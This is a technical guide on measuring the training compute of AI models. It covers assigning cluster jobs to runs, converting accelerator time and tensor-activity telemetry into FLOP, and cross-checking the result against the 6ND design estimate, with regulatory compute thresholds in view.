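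The third option is to infer the run afterwards, by matching the checkpoint that one job loaded to the job that saved it and by comparing the jobs' configurations. This requires no extra work from researchers and is the only option for old jobs, but it takes skilled labour and depends on files that may no longer exist. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.checkpointing* includes a function that deletes older temporary checkpoints and by default keeps only the latest, and engineers also move and overwrite folders. A permanent log of each save and load, with a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, would still link the jobs after the files were gone.

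Configurations are weaker evidence than checkpoints because a configuration alone can't be used to distinguish restarts of one run from separate experiments with the same settings. Pedersen and colleagues also examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran over two weeks and found only 80 distinct configurations, an average of 7.6 jobs per configuration.

A large developer would do best to require a tag at submission, because no other method covers every job, and to trust the framework's record of loaded checkpoints over the tag when they disagree. Inferring a job's run is then needed only for old jobs and spot checks. Counting the disagreements is also useful, because if tags and checkpoints conflict in one job out of ten, jobs that have only a tag probably have errors at a similar rate.

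### Why two tables are needed

Suppose the developer also makes a coding model by fine-tuning the example model's pretrained weights, which takes 0.5×10^25 FLOP. One table lists every run once:

| Run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8×10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.8×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0×10^25 |
| Fine-tuning for coding | 0.5×10^25 |
| Total | 9.1×10^25 |

The other gives each model its whole history:

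| Model | Runs behind it | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | Pretraining, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning | 8.6×10^25 |
| Coding model | Pretraining, fine-tuning for coding | 5.3×10^25 |

The run table assigns each attempt to exactly one run or to another purpose, such as evaluation, so its total shouldn't exceed the FLOP the cluster performed. If it does, the developer has counted something twice. This check doesn't work for the model table, which correctly counts the pretraining under both models because both depend on all of it. Its two entries therefore add up to 13.9×10^25 FLOP, which is 4.8×10^25 more than the cluster performed.

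A developer with only the run table would have to assign the pretraining to one of the models. If they assigned it to the example model, the coding model would appear to have used 0.5×10^25 FLOP, half the European threshold of 10^25, when its real total is more than five times the threshold. A developer with only the model table could report both models correctly but could not tell if a run was missing from both totals.

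The model table also needs to record where each run branched off. The learning-rate test in job 7033 started from step 13,000 of about 140,000, so its weights inherit about 4.5×10^24 FLOP of pretraining rather than the full 4.8×10^25. Counting rules also belong in this table, such as the European Commission's inclusion of compute used to generate synthetic data.

OLMo-core and NVIDIA's framework both save a running count of operations in the checkpoint, but this count can't always replace the tables, because what it covers depends on how the run started. When OLMo-core starts a run from another run's checkpoint, it loads the old counters by default if the checkpoint contains them, so the new run's count includes its parent's operations. Adding the final counts of parent and child would then count the parent twice. If an engineer turns off this loading, the new run's count starts from zero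 and leaves out the parent's operations. The developer can still use the saved count to cross-check an attempt by subtracting the value at the start of the attempt from the value at the end.

### Common faults and how they show

Missing tags are the easiest fault to find. The developer can sort all jobs with no tag or a default tag by accelerator-hours and review the largest first. Job 7020 would stand out, since few throwaway tests use 20,000 accelerators for two days. A long series of medium-sized jobs is easier to miss, so the developer should also group jobs by user and working directory.

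Joining on reused job names or numbers merges unrelated runs. According to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*, a new job can take a deleted job's name, but every object created over the cluster's lifetime has a different UID. Slurm's job numbers start again after they reach a maximum. The usual symptom is a "run" whose step counter drops back to zero or whose configuration changes to describe a different model. The join should therefore use the Kubernetes UID or the Slurm SLUID, with names only as hints.

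If the clocks of the scheduler and the monitoring system disagree, some telemetry is assigned to the wrong job. A sign of this is that accelerators seem busy just before a job starts and idle just before it ends, or idle just after it starts and busy just after it ends, by the same interval on job after job. A one-minute error affects less than 0.02% of the readings on a 96-hour attempt, but a third of those on a three-minute job. Time zones can cause larger errors. Slurm's default date format doesn't include the time zone, so combining logs from two sites can shift every job by hours.

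In an interactive session, a researcher reserves machines and types commands by hand. One job record may cover debugging, an evaluation and a day of real training, none of which appears in the submission command. The job's end state doesn't help much either. Of the 7,399 jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, 34% ended by reaching their time limit, including both interactive sessions and checkpointed training jobs that were meant to run until the limit. The developer has to divide the session using the training software's own start and stop times, and record the remaining time as experimentation or unattributed compute.

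Runs that move between clusters leave a gap in the sequence of checkpoints. Suppose the local cluster saved its last checkpoint at step 40,000 and the next local job loaded step 70,000. Another cluster performed the 30,000 steps in between, which for the example model is about 1.0×10^25 FLOP, as much as the whole European threshold. Slurm can collect several clusters' records in one database if each cluster has a unique name and each user name refers to the same person everywhere, but the sacct command still shows only the local cluster by default. A cloud provider's records will usually be in a separate system with different job numbers, so the run identifier should be stored in the checkpoint so that it moves with the weights.

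Published studies of job logs are a good guide to matching telemetry with scheduler jobs, but a poor guide to which records to discard. Cankur and colleagues removed telemetry that matched no job, jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs whose GPUs were active less than 1% of the time, which left 75,703 jobs. These filters made sense for a study of typical scientific work, but a developer that applied them could discard a training run because an infrastructure engineer had launched it from a staff account.

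Very short jobs matter least. On the Princeton cluster, jobs that lasted under a minute and never used their GPUs made up 14% of all jobs but only 0.02% of reserved GPU time. Idle jobs of all lengths accounted for 2.8% of reserved GPU time, and about three-quarters of that idle time came from jobs that lasted more than eight hours. The developer should keep the idle hours in the run table, where they count as machine time but add almost no operations.

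Gaps in telemetry can leave jobs out of a training run's compute total. Pedersen and colleagues followed a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs through 174 Slurm jobs, which lasted 711 hours in total, or about four hours each. They included only jobs that used exactly 6,144 GPUs and had both kinds of efficiency data, with the training software reporting at least every 90 seconds. Those jobs were enough to test a measurement method, but any other jobs in the run would also count toward its compute. A developer has to include attempts that lack telemetry, estimate their operations from similar attempts in the same run, and mark the figures as estimates.

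## Converting accelerator time and telemetry into operations

Once a developer knows which attempts belong to a run, it can add up the run's accelerator time. It also needs to know how fast the chips worked, because two jobs with identical entries in the scheduler's log may have performed very different numbers of operations.

### The hardware formula

A chip with a peak throughput of H operations per second, working at an average fraction U of that peak for L seconds, performs L × H × U operations. For N identical chips, the total is:

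C = N × L × H × U

Both the European Commission and Erben and colleagues give this formula. The developer gets N and L from the scheduler and H from the chip's specifications. An H100's peak is 989×10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for training. The example model's pretraining used 20,000 H100s for 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at an average of 40% of peak:

20,000 × 6.05×10^6 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.8×10^25 FLOP

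Most of the uncertainty is in U. Language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues. From that range alone, the developer could only estimate that pretraining took between 2.4×10^25 and 7.2×10^25 FLOP. Adding the 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the two later stages to the higher figure would put the model above 10^26.

The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization. That is acceptable for a rough estimate of somebody else's model, but it can be far too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, reports 21% for steady pretraining and a median of 13.7% for a later stage. Assuming 50% would have overstated the pretraining compute by a factor of more than two.

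The pretraining figure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* falls from 21% to 18% when the average includes the slow period after each restart. U and L therefore have to cover the same time. If a developer multiplied the 21% figure by the time for all the steps, the total would be about 17% too high.

When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission tells providers to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips at 20% utilisation for one week and 20,000 at 44% for the next. The second week uses twice as many chips, so it gets twice the weight, and the average utilisation is 36%. Using the simple average of 32% would make the total 11% too low.

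A similar problem arises with mixed hardware. The Commission suggests averaging the chips' peaks, weighted by the number of each type, but this works only if the types have similar utilisation. A GB200 has about two and a half times the peak of an H100. If a run uses 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 10,000 GB200s at 20%, multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a total 17% too high. It is safer to start a new calculation whenever the chip type, number format or typical utilisation changes.

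### Why "GPU utilisation" is the wrong reading

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tools report GPU utilisation, which the *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of time in the last sample period, a second or less, when at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. This is a different measure from U, although the two look similar. One small kernel that uses a fraction of the chip, or one that is waiting for data, can produce a reading of 100%.

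If the example developer's dashboard showed 95% throughout pretraining and the developer used that as U, it would calculate 1.1×10^26 FLOP. That is more than twice the real figure and would put pretraining alone above the American threshold.

A fixed correction factor wouldn't reliably convert GPU utilisation into operations, because the error changes with batch size, the number of examples a chip processes at once. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) varied batch size in almost 3,000 short training tests on six types of GPU for *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*. With a batch size of 1, the chips achieved about 1% of their peak operations per second, but the utilisation reading on the NVIDIA models was 40–55%, dozens of times too high. With a batch size of 128, the chips achieved 28–44% of peak and the NVIDIA reading was close to 90%, two or three times too high.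 On an AMD chip, the MI210, the reading was 100% at every batch size.

NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes more useful counters in the company's data-centre monitoring software. One measures how much of the time the chip's multiprocessors, its main groups of arithmetic units, have work assigned. It counts work waiting for memory as active, so it has some of the same weakness. Tensor activity is much closer to what the developer needs. It is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active. Pedersen and colleagues cite research showing that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model, so a counter that covers only matrix multiplication misses very little.

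GPU utilisation and tensor activity can differ widely without anything being wrong. *Measuring MFU and job performance*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, explains that high GPU utilisation with low tensor activity is normal for jobs that spend much of their time moving data. It treats tensor activity as an upper limit on a job's efficiency.

### Correcting tensor activity for clock speed

Tensor activity is only an upper limit because it measures a fraction of cycles, and the length of a cycle varies. A chip slows its clock to limit power and heat, while its specified peak assumes the maximum clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, correct for this in a measure they call Overall FLOP Utilisation (OFU):

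U ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If an H100's tensor cores are active for 50% of cycles and its clock runs at 1,464 MHz out of a possible 1,830, its OFU is 50% × 80%, or 40%.

The clock correction can be large. During one sustained matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues recorded clock speeds from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, averaging 1,352 MHz. That average is 74% of the maximum clock speed, so an estimate based on tensor activity alone would have overstated the operations by about 35%.

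*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) reports the same dependence on clock speed in two other H100 activity counters, neither of which measures tensor activity. The team, at RWTH Aachen University, compared the counters' readings with those of a detailed profiling tool on three test applications. The raw readings were off by an average of 28 percentage points for one counter and 9 for the other, and correcting for clock speed cut the errors to about 2 and 1. The team also noticed that tensor activity seemed to depend on the clock.

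OFU requires no changes to training code, so it also covered the roughly 80% of NVIDIA's workloads that didn't report their own efficiency. But the developer needs to handle the readings carefully.

The maximum clock speed is easy to get wrong because an H100's general maximum is 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in training. Pedersen and colleagues show that the lower number reproduces the published peak: 132 multiprocessors × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1,830 million cycles per second is 989×10^12 FLOP/s. If the developer divided by 1,980 and still used 989×10^12 as the peak, the pretraining total would fall from 4.8×10^25 to 4.4×10^25. Using 1,980 to calculate the peak as well would leave the total unchanged, because the maximum clock speed cancels out when U is multiplied by H.

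The readings also have to be frequent enough. Tensor activity is a true average over the collection period, but only for periods of up to 30 seconds. The clock reading is a snapshot, so it may not be typical of the period. In tests on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that sampling the clock every 30 seconds for 50 minutes kept the sampling error below about 0.2 percentage points, on an OFU of around 55%. Sampling every 30 seconds is therefore enough for a long run, but not for a job that lasts a minute or two.

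The developer should multiply tensor activity by clock speed for each sample and then average the results, as Pedersen and colleagues do. Chips tend to slow down when working hardest, so averaging first overstates the total. Suppose a chip spends half its time at 80% tensor activity and 1,300 MHz, and the other half at 10% and 1,830 MHz. Multiplying first gives an OFU of 33%, while averaging first gives 38%.

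Monitoring software can return blank or zero readings while a GPU is working. Engineers may have to pause the software to use a detailed profiling tool, and NVIDIA warns that this stops the readings for every GPU the software manages on that machine. The software then returns blanks. It can also return zeros if someone requests incompatible counters too frequently. Treating either as idle time would remove real work from the total, so the developer should fill these gaps with an estimate from neighbouring samples.

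Other companies' chips need different methods. On Google's TPUs, the compiler writes the model's operation count into the execution trace. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, takes the count directly from those traces. The count already covers all the chips in the run, so multiplying it by the number of chips would overstate the total by that factor.

### Padding

Tensor cores process matrices in fixed-size blocks called tiles. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the remaining space with zeros. The chip multiplies these zeros too, so it performs operations that the model doesn't need.

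Pedersen and colleagues measured how much extra work padding adds for square matrices. For matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide, with widths that are a multiple of 128, it added 2–3% on average and at most about 9%. For less convenient widths, it added about 5% on average and up to 12%. Matrices under 512 wide could need more than 50% extra work, but large models rarely use them.

To remove the padding, the developer can use a profiling tool to count the operations the chip performs for a multiplication, then compare that count with the number mathematically required. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix requires 2MNK operations. A training run repeats nearly the same multiplications at every step, so profiling one step for each configuration and applying the ratio to the whole attempt should be enough.

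### How accurate the method is

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, where they knew the exact number of operations. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format, 3,500 in all, on H100s and GB200s. Uncorrected OFU was usually 1–2 percentage points too high. After they removed the padding, 95–100% of the results were within 2 points of the true value. These are very good results, but the tests sampled the counters 10,000 times per second and ran nothing except matrix multiplication.

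The gaps were much larger in real training. The team compared OFU with the utilisation reported by training software for 608 jobs on H100s. Both averaged about 25%, but for individual jobs they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of that 25%. For comparison, the Commission asks that a provider's estimate be accurate to within 30%. A quarter of the example model's 8.6×10^25 FLOP is 2.2×10^25, which is more than the model's margin below the American threshold.

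The comparison probably makes OFU look worse than it is, because the software miscounted the operations in 82 of the jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation between the two measures rises from 0.53 to 0.78, but the two still differ by more than 10 points in one job in six.

Agreement was generally better for large jobs, which matter most for a threshold. This table shows some of the job sizes in the study:

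| GPUs | Jobs | Average utilisation reported by software | Average gap (percentage points) | Gap relative to utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

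The average gap was below 5 points for every job size from 768 GPUs up. But size may not be the cause, since the gap was also small for the 64-GPU jobs. Many of the jobs also shared a configuration, so a row in the table may reflect a few models rather than a general effect of size.

The errors may not cancel out over a long run. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs all had nearly the same gap, roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points. Attempts in one run share a model and settings, so if OFU is 10% too high for one attempt, it is probably about 10% too high for the rest.

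The best evidence for a single large run comes from the pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs, where OFU and the software's figure agreed to within one percentage point on average. The moment-by-moment correlation between the two was 0.718. It rose to 0.977 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged each job, because short-term noise cancelled out. A high correlation shows only that the two measures rise and fall together, and it would have been the same if OFU had been 20% too high throughout.

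### Model and hardware utilisation

Training software usually reports utilisation as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires, divided by the elapsed time and expressed as a share of peak. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) instead uses the operations the chips performed. OFU is an estimate of HFU. MFU and HFU differ mainly because HFU counts recomputation, which the Commission's rules exclude from the total and some other rules include.

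Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes two, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes four. With full recomputation, the chips repeat the forward pass instead of storing most of the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which raises the total to eight.

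The chips therefore perform 8/6, or 4/3, of the operations that the model requires. If the example model's pretraining used full recomputation, an MFU of 40% would correspond to about 53% on the chips' counters. The hardware formula would then give 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and the developer would multiply by 3/4 to recover 4.8×10^25. The other 1.6×10^25 is recomputation, which makes up most of the 2.6×10^25 in the developer's records for all three stages.

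Pedersen and colleagues found this difference in an 8-billion-parameter image and video model trained on 256 GB200s. The software reported 26%, while OFU was 34%. They traced the gap to full recomputation, which the software's formula left out. Including it raised the software's figure to 33%. Under the usual definitions, 26% was a correct MFU and 33% is an HFU, although they describe the original formula as incomplete. For a total that excludes recomputation, the developer should use 26% or multiply the OFU by 3/4, which gives 25.5%.

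The 3/4 correction applies only to full recomputation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes a selective method that repeats only the parts of each layer that take up a lot of memory but take few operations to calculate. It added 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters. Multiplying by 3/4 for either model would make the total about 23% too low. Developers can also recompute some layers in full and store the results of the others. If they recomputed half the layers, the chips would perform about seven operations for every six required, and the correction would be 6/7.

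The slowdown from recomputation isn't a reliable guide to the extra operations. When Korthikanti and colleagues tested one layer of a smaller model, full recomputation added 39% to the time, although it should add only a third to the operations. Selective recomputation added 7% to the time. The developer needs to know the recomputation setting used in each attempt and has to change the factor if engineers changed the setting partway through.

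The developer also needs to know whether a utilisation figure is already an MFU. Applying the 3/4 correction to the example model's 40% MFU would remove recomputation twice and reduce the pretraining total to 3.6×10^25 FLOP. If the developer had a counter reading of 53% but no record of the recomputation setting, it couldn't tell whether the model required 4.8×10^25 or 6.4×10^25 FLOP, a difference larger than the model's margin below 10^26 FLOP.

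### Number formats and peak throughput

Tensor activity doesn't depend on the format of the numbers, because it counts active cycles. The number of operations in a cycle does depend on it. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per cycle in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16, so the same activity reading represents twice the compute. The table shows the peaks and how the example's pretraining total would change if U stayed at 40%:

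| Format | H100 peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | GB200 peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | Example pretraining on H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 494.5 | 1,250 | 2.4×10^25 |
| BF16 | 989 | 2,500 | 4.8×10^25 |
| FP8 | 1,978 | 5,000 | 9.6×10^25 |
| FP4 | Not available | 10,000 | Not applicable |

Switching to a smaller format rarely gives the full increase in speed. On large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues found that a GB200 was 3.27 times as fast in FP8 as in TF32, rather than four times, and 6.10 times as fast in NVIDIA's version of FP4, rather than eight. The drop in utilisation reflects most of the shortfall, but not all. The speeds they calculated from OFU were 3.51 and 6.75 times the TF32 speed, so counter-based totals may be somewhat too high in the smallest formats.

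Specifications can also mislead because NVIDIA advertises some peaks for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a regular pattern. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from an advertised 360×10^15 FLOP/s for a system of 72 GB200s, which is 5,000×10^12 per chip. The peak for ordinary dense calculations is half that. A developer that used the sparse figure as H with a utilisation measured against the dense peak would calculate twice the correct total.

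Published utilisation figures don't always use the peak for the training format, so H in the formula must be the same peak that was used to calculate U. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, for example, divides the speed of FP4 training by the BF16 peak and calls the result "BF16 MFU". This is a valid way to compare speeds, but the developer has to multiply the figure by the BF16 peak to recover the operations. Using the FP4 peak would make the total four times too high.

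Many runs mix formats, for example by using FP8 for most matrix multiplications and BF16 for those that need more precision. Pedersen and colleagues combine the peaks in a harmonic mean weighted by operations:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

Here F₁ is the number of operations in the first format and P₁ is that format's peak, and so on. Each fraction is the time those operations would take at full speed, so the formula divides all the operations by the total time they would need. If an H100 performs 75% of its operations in FP8 and 25% in BF16, its effective peak is about 1,582×10^12 FLOP/s. An ordinary weighted average would give 1,731×10^12, which is 9% too high because it does not account for the extra time BF16 operations take.

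The developer can use this formula without knowing the total operations in advance. It needs the share of operations in each format, which it can work out from the model's design and the training configuration. At 40% utilisation, the example's pretraining would come to 7.7×10^25 FLOP with this mix of formats, and the whole model would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

The mix of number formats can change during a run. On the 6,144-GPU run, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone while they looked for faults. The chips performed about the same number of operations per second, but utilisation rose because the effective peak was lower. A developer that multiplied the new utilisation by the old peak would have recorded an increase in compute that didn't happen.

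Sometimes the developer doesn't know which number format a job used. Erben and colleagues consider a related case, in which several processes using different formats share a chip and one reading covers them all. They recommend assuming the smallest format in use and applying its peak throughput. This may overestimate the total, but it is unlikely to miss a model that should face scrutiny.

That rule is useful for sorting jobs, because nobody needs to investigate the format of a job that is too small to matter even at the FP8 peak. The rule is too crude for a large run, because it could double the total on an H100 and quadruple it on a GB200 that can use FP4. In the example, it would give 9.6×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and put the model's total well above 10^26. Before deciding that the model has passed the threshold, the developer should find the run's training configuration, which normally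 specifies the format.

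## Counting operations from the model's design and comparing the two estimates

A developer can also estimate a run's operations from the model's size and the amount of text it processed, without any readings from the chips. This estimate and the hardware estimate go wrong for different reasons, so comparing them can expose mistakes in either.

### Six operations per parameter and token

Training takes about six operations per parameter and token because a language model consists mostly of large matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which accounts for two of the six. The backward pass accounts for the other four, because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue back to the previous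 layer. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate to study how models improve with scale, and the European Commission gives it as an approximation for some large dense language models. The example model has 200 billion parameters and processed 40 trillion tokens in pretraining:

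6 × 2×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 4.8×10^25 FLOP

This matches the hardware figure. The match is informative only if the utilisation in the hardware formula came from the chips' counters. Training software calculates MFU from its own count of operations, so putting that MFU into the hardware formula gives the same count back. If that count were three times too high, the hardware estimate would be too, and the two estimates would still agree.

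### Long contexts

The 6ND formula leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Preparing the tokens for comparison uses parameters, so the formula counts it. The comparisons themselves don't use parameters, and their number grows with sequence length.

Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N operations per token, plus 2 × layers × sequence length × width. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In a standard design, N is about 12 × layers × width², so the comparisons increase the total by this fraction:

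sequence length ÷ (12 × width)

Suppose the example model has a width of 16,384. Each row of the table shows its pretraining compute if all 40 trillion tokens came in sequences of a given length. The plain formula gives 4.8×10^25 FLOP at every length.

| Sequence length (tokens) | Increase from attention | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2% | 4.9×10^25 |
| 8,192 | 4% | 5.0×10^25 |
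| 32,768 | 17% | 5.6×10^25 |
| 131,072 | 67% | 8.0×10^25 |

At the longest length, the two later stages would take the model to 11.8×10^25 FLOP, well past the American threshold.

Small models are narrower, so attention becomes a significant share of their operations at shorter sequence lengths. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on using AI to develop training software, attention made up 18.8% of the operations for a model with half a billion parameters at a sequence length of only 4,096 tokens. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes small models that were each trained on 10 billion tokens at different sequence lengths. For a given model, 6ND is the same at every length, but the GPU hours rose noticeably beyond about 8,000 tokens.

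Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the extra term because they mostly used 1,024-token sequences, and their models' width was far greater than a twelfth of that length. The Commission repeats the test in a footnote but compares a twelfth of the sequence length with the number of parameters instead of the width. By that test, the example model would pass easily at any length up to hundreds of billions of tokens. This looks like a mistake, and developers should use the width.

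Published formulas also differ on how many comparisons to count. A language model normally compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the work. *ForgeTrain* includes this reduction, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, has an attention term twice as large as Kaplan's. Developers often pack several documents into one sequence and block comparisons between them, which makes document length matter more than sequence length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that, with this blocking, attention accounted for only about 2% of pretraining operations.

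For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8×10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation of about 4.06×10^25, which is 7% higher. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used sequences of 131,000. The same mix would add about 7% to the example model's pretraining compute estimate, and the long sequences would account for nearly half of that increase. A developer can therefore use 6ND for a stage with short sequences but should calculate attention separately for any long-context stage.

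### Which parameters and tokens to count

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N should be the number of active parameters, those that a given token uses. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started from the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Setting N to 397 billion would make the compute estimate 23 times too high.

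Developers sometimes freeze part of a model during fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the chips don't need to compute an update for it. If the developer of the example model froze 150 billion of its 200 billion parameters, the average would fall to 4.5 operations per parameter, and 6ND would be a third too high. The count falls further if the frozen layers come first in the model, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches them, leaving only the two forward operations for each frozen parameter.

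The input table, which converts each token into numbers, also contains parameters, but the chip looks up an entry instead of multiplying by the whole table. The output layer, which scores every possible next token, does need a multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore includes the output layer in N and excludes the input table. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the input table would make up about 1% of the example model, so this choice matters only for small models.

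D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which is above the European indicator for general-purpose models. Using the dataset's size as D would give about 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the indicator.

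Padding tokens can instead raise the count. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which describes the training of a computer-using model, counts every packed sequence at its full capacity of 32,768 tokens, including any padding. This count is better for comparison with the hardware figure if the chips also process the padding, but it overstates how much data the model learnt from.

### Errors in the training software's count

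Training software can do this calculation automatically, but its formula has to match the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues found two errors in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, by looking at the jobs where the software's estimate differed most from the one based on the chips' counters.

One job trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 GPUs. The software reported 54.27% utilisation, which made the job look like one of the most efficient on NVIDIA's clusters, but the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, so its count was about three times too high.

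The software's corrected figure was 18.45%. The counters' figure had been less than half the software's original figure, but it was well above the corrected one. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap. Full recomputation would account for most of it, since 18.45% × 4/3 is 24.6%, but they don't say whether the job used it.

The other error affected a model with 8 billion parameters that combined several kinds of layer, including attention, mixture-of-experts and Mamba, an alternative to attention. The software counted every layer as if it contained attention and a dense block, so it reported 24.51%, while the counters showed 15.56%. After engineers corrected the formula, the software's estimates for later runs of a similar model agreed with the counters to within 3–4%.

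This table applies each error to the example model's pretraining. The second factor is approximate, because it assumes that the counters were right.

| Error | Overcount | Pretraining (FLOP) | Whole model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression before the experts ignored | 2.9 times | 14.1×10^25 | 17.9×10^25 |
| Every layer counted as attention and a dense block | 1.6 times | 7.6×10^25 | 11.4×10^25 |

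Either error would put the model above 10^26 FLOP when its real total is 8.6×10^25. The developer might then publish reports and start reviews that the law didn't require. An undercount is worse, because a model could pass a threshold without anyone noticing. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an undercount by calflops, an automatic counting tool that left out attention products. The researchers had to recalculate the compute of the affected runs.

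Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software's formula. Their evidence supports this for the two cases they traced, but many other jobs also had large gaps, and they don't report a cause for each one. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the counters are right whenever the two estimates disagree.

### How far apart the estimates usually are

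Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had published enough information to use both methods. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They don't report which method tended to give the higher figure. With that much spread, some pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two, although they also cite earlier research in which the maximum difference was a factor of two.

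A developer with complete records should do better than outsiders working from publications. But even the average disagreement would matter for the example model. If the hardware estimate for pretraining were 1.4 times the design estimate, it would be 6.7×10^25 FLOP, and the model's total would rise from 8.6×10^25 to 10.5×10^25 FLOP.

An implausible utilisation figure can be a sign of error even before anyone makes a second estimate. For continued pretraining, Chen and colleagues used the Commission's hardware formula with 85% utilisation, a figure they had measured on a smaller model and applied to a larger one. Utilisation is usually 20–60%, and at 40% the larger model's total would fall from 4.6×10^23 to 3.3×10^23 FLOP. The 85% may be correct, but software would also produce a figure that high if it overcounted operations or used too low a value for the hardware's peak throughput.

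### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The developer should compare the estimates for each attempt as well as for the whole run, because errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose the counters give 5.0×10^25 FLOP for the example model's pretraining, only 5% above the design estimate. But the run used full recomputation, so the counters should have given 6.4×10^25 FLOP. The hardware total is lower because it omits 30,000 of the 140,000 training steps, which ran on another cluster. For each recorded attempt, the hardware figure would be a third higher than the design figure, which would reveal the omission.

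If the estimates disagree, the developer can check five possible causes in this order:

| Check | What the fault looks like | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The hardware figure is up to a third too high | The recomputation setting for each attempt |
| Number format | The hardware figure is wrong by a factor of about 2 or 4, or changes when engineers switch formats | The training configuration and the peak in the formula |
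| Parameter count | The design figure is wrong by the same factor in every attempt with that model | The matrix sizes in a checkpoint, and which parameters are active or frozen |
| Token count | The design figure is too low by the number of passes through the data, or becomes wrong when the batch size changes | Steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence |
| Missing job intervals | Individual attempts agree, but the hardware total is too low and there is a gap in the step numbers | Checkpoints and the scheduler's records, including those of other clusters |

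Recomputation and number format come first because the developer can check both in the configuration within minutes and because they produce recognisable ratios. The design estimate doesn't depend on the number format. If the example model had trained in FP8 and the developer had used the BF16 peak, the hardware figure would be 2.4×10^25 FLOP, half the design figure.

The parameter check should also cover the formula, including any attention term. If the gap between the two estimates grows with sequence length, the formula is probably missing that term. For an unusual design, the developer can profile one training step and compare the measured operation count with the formula's result.

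After a failure, chips may repeat steps that the final token count includes only once. Missing intervals should be checked last because finding them can mean searching another cluster's records. The developer should take the token count from the final checkpoint, provided that its counter carried over between attempts. If the developer adds up tokens from the job logs instead, both estimates will omit any missing job and will still agree.

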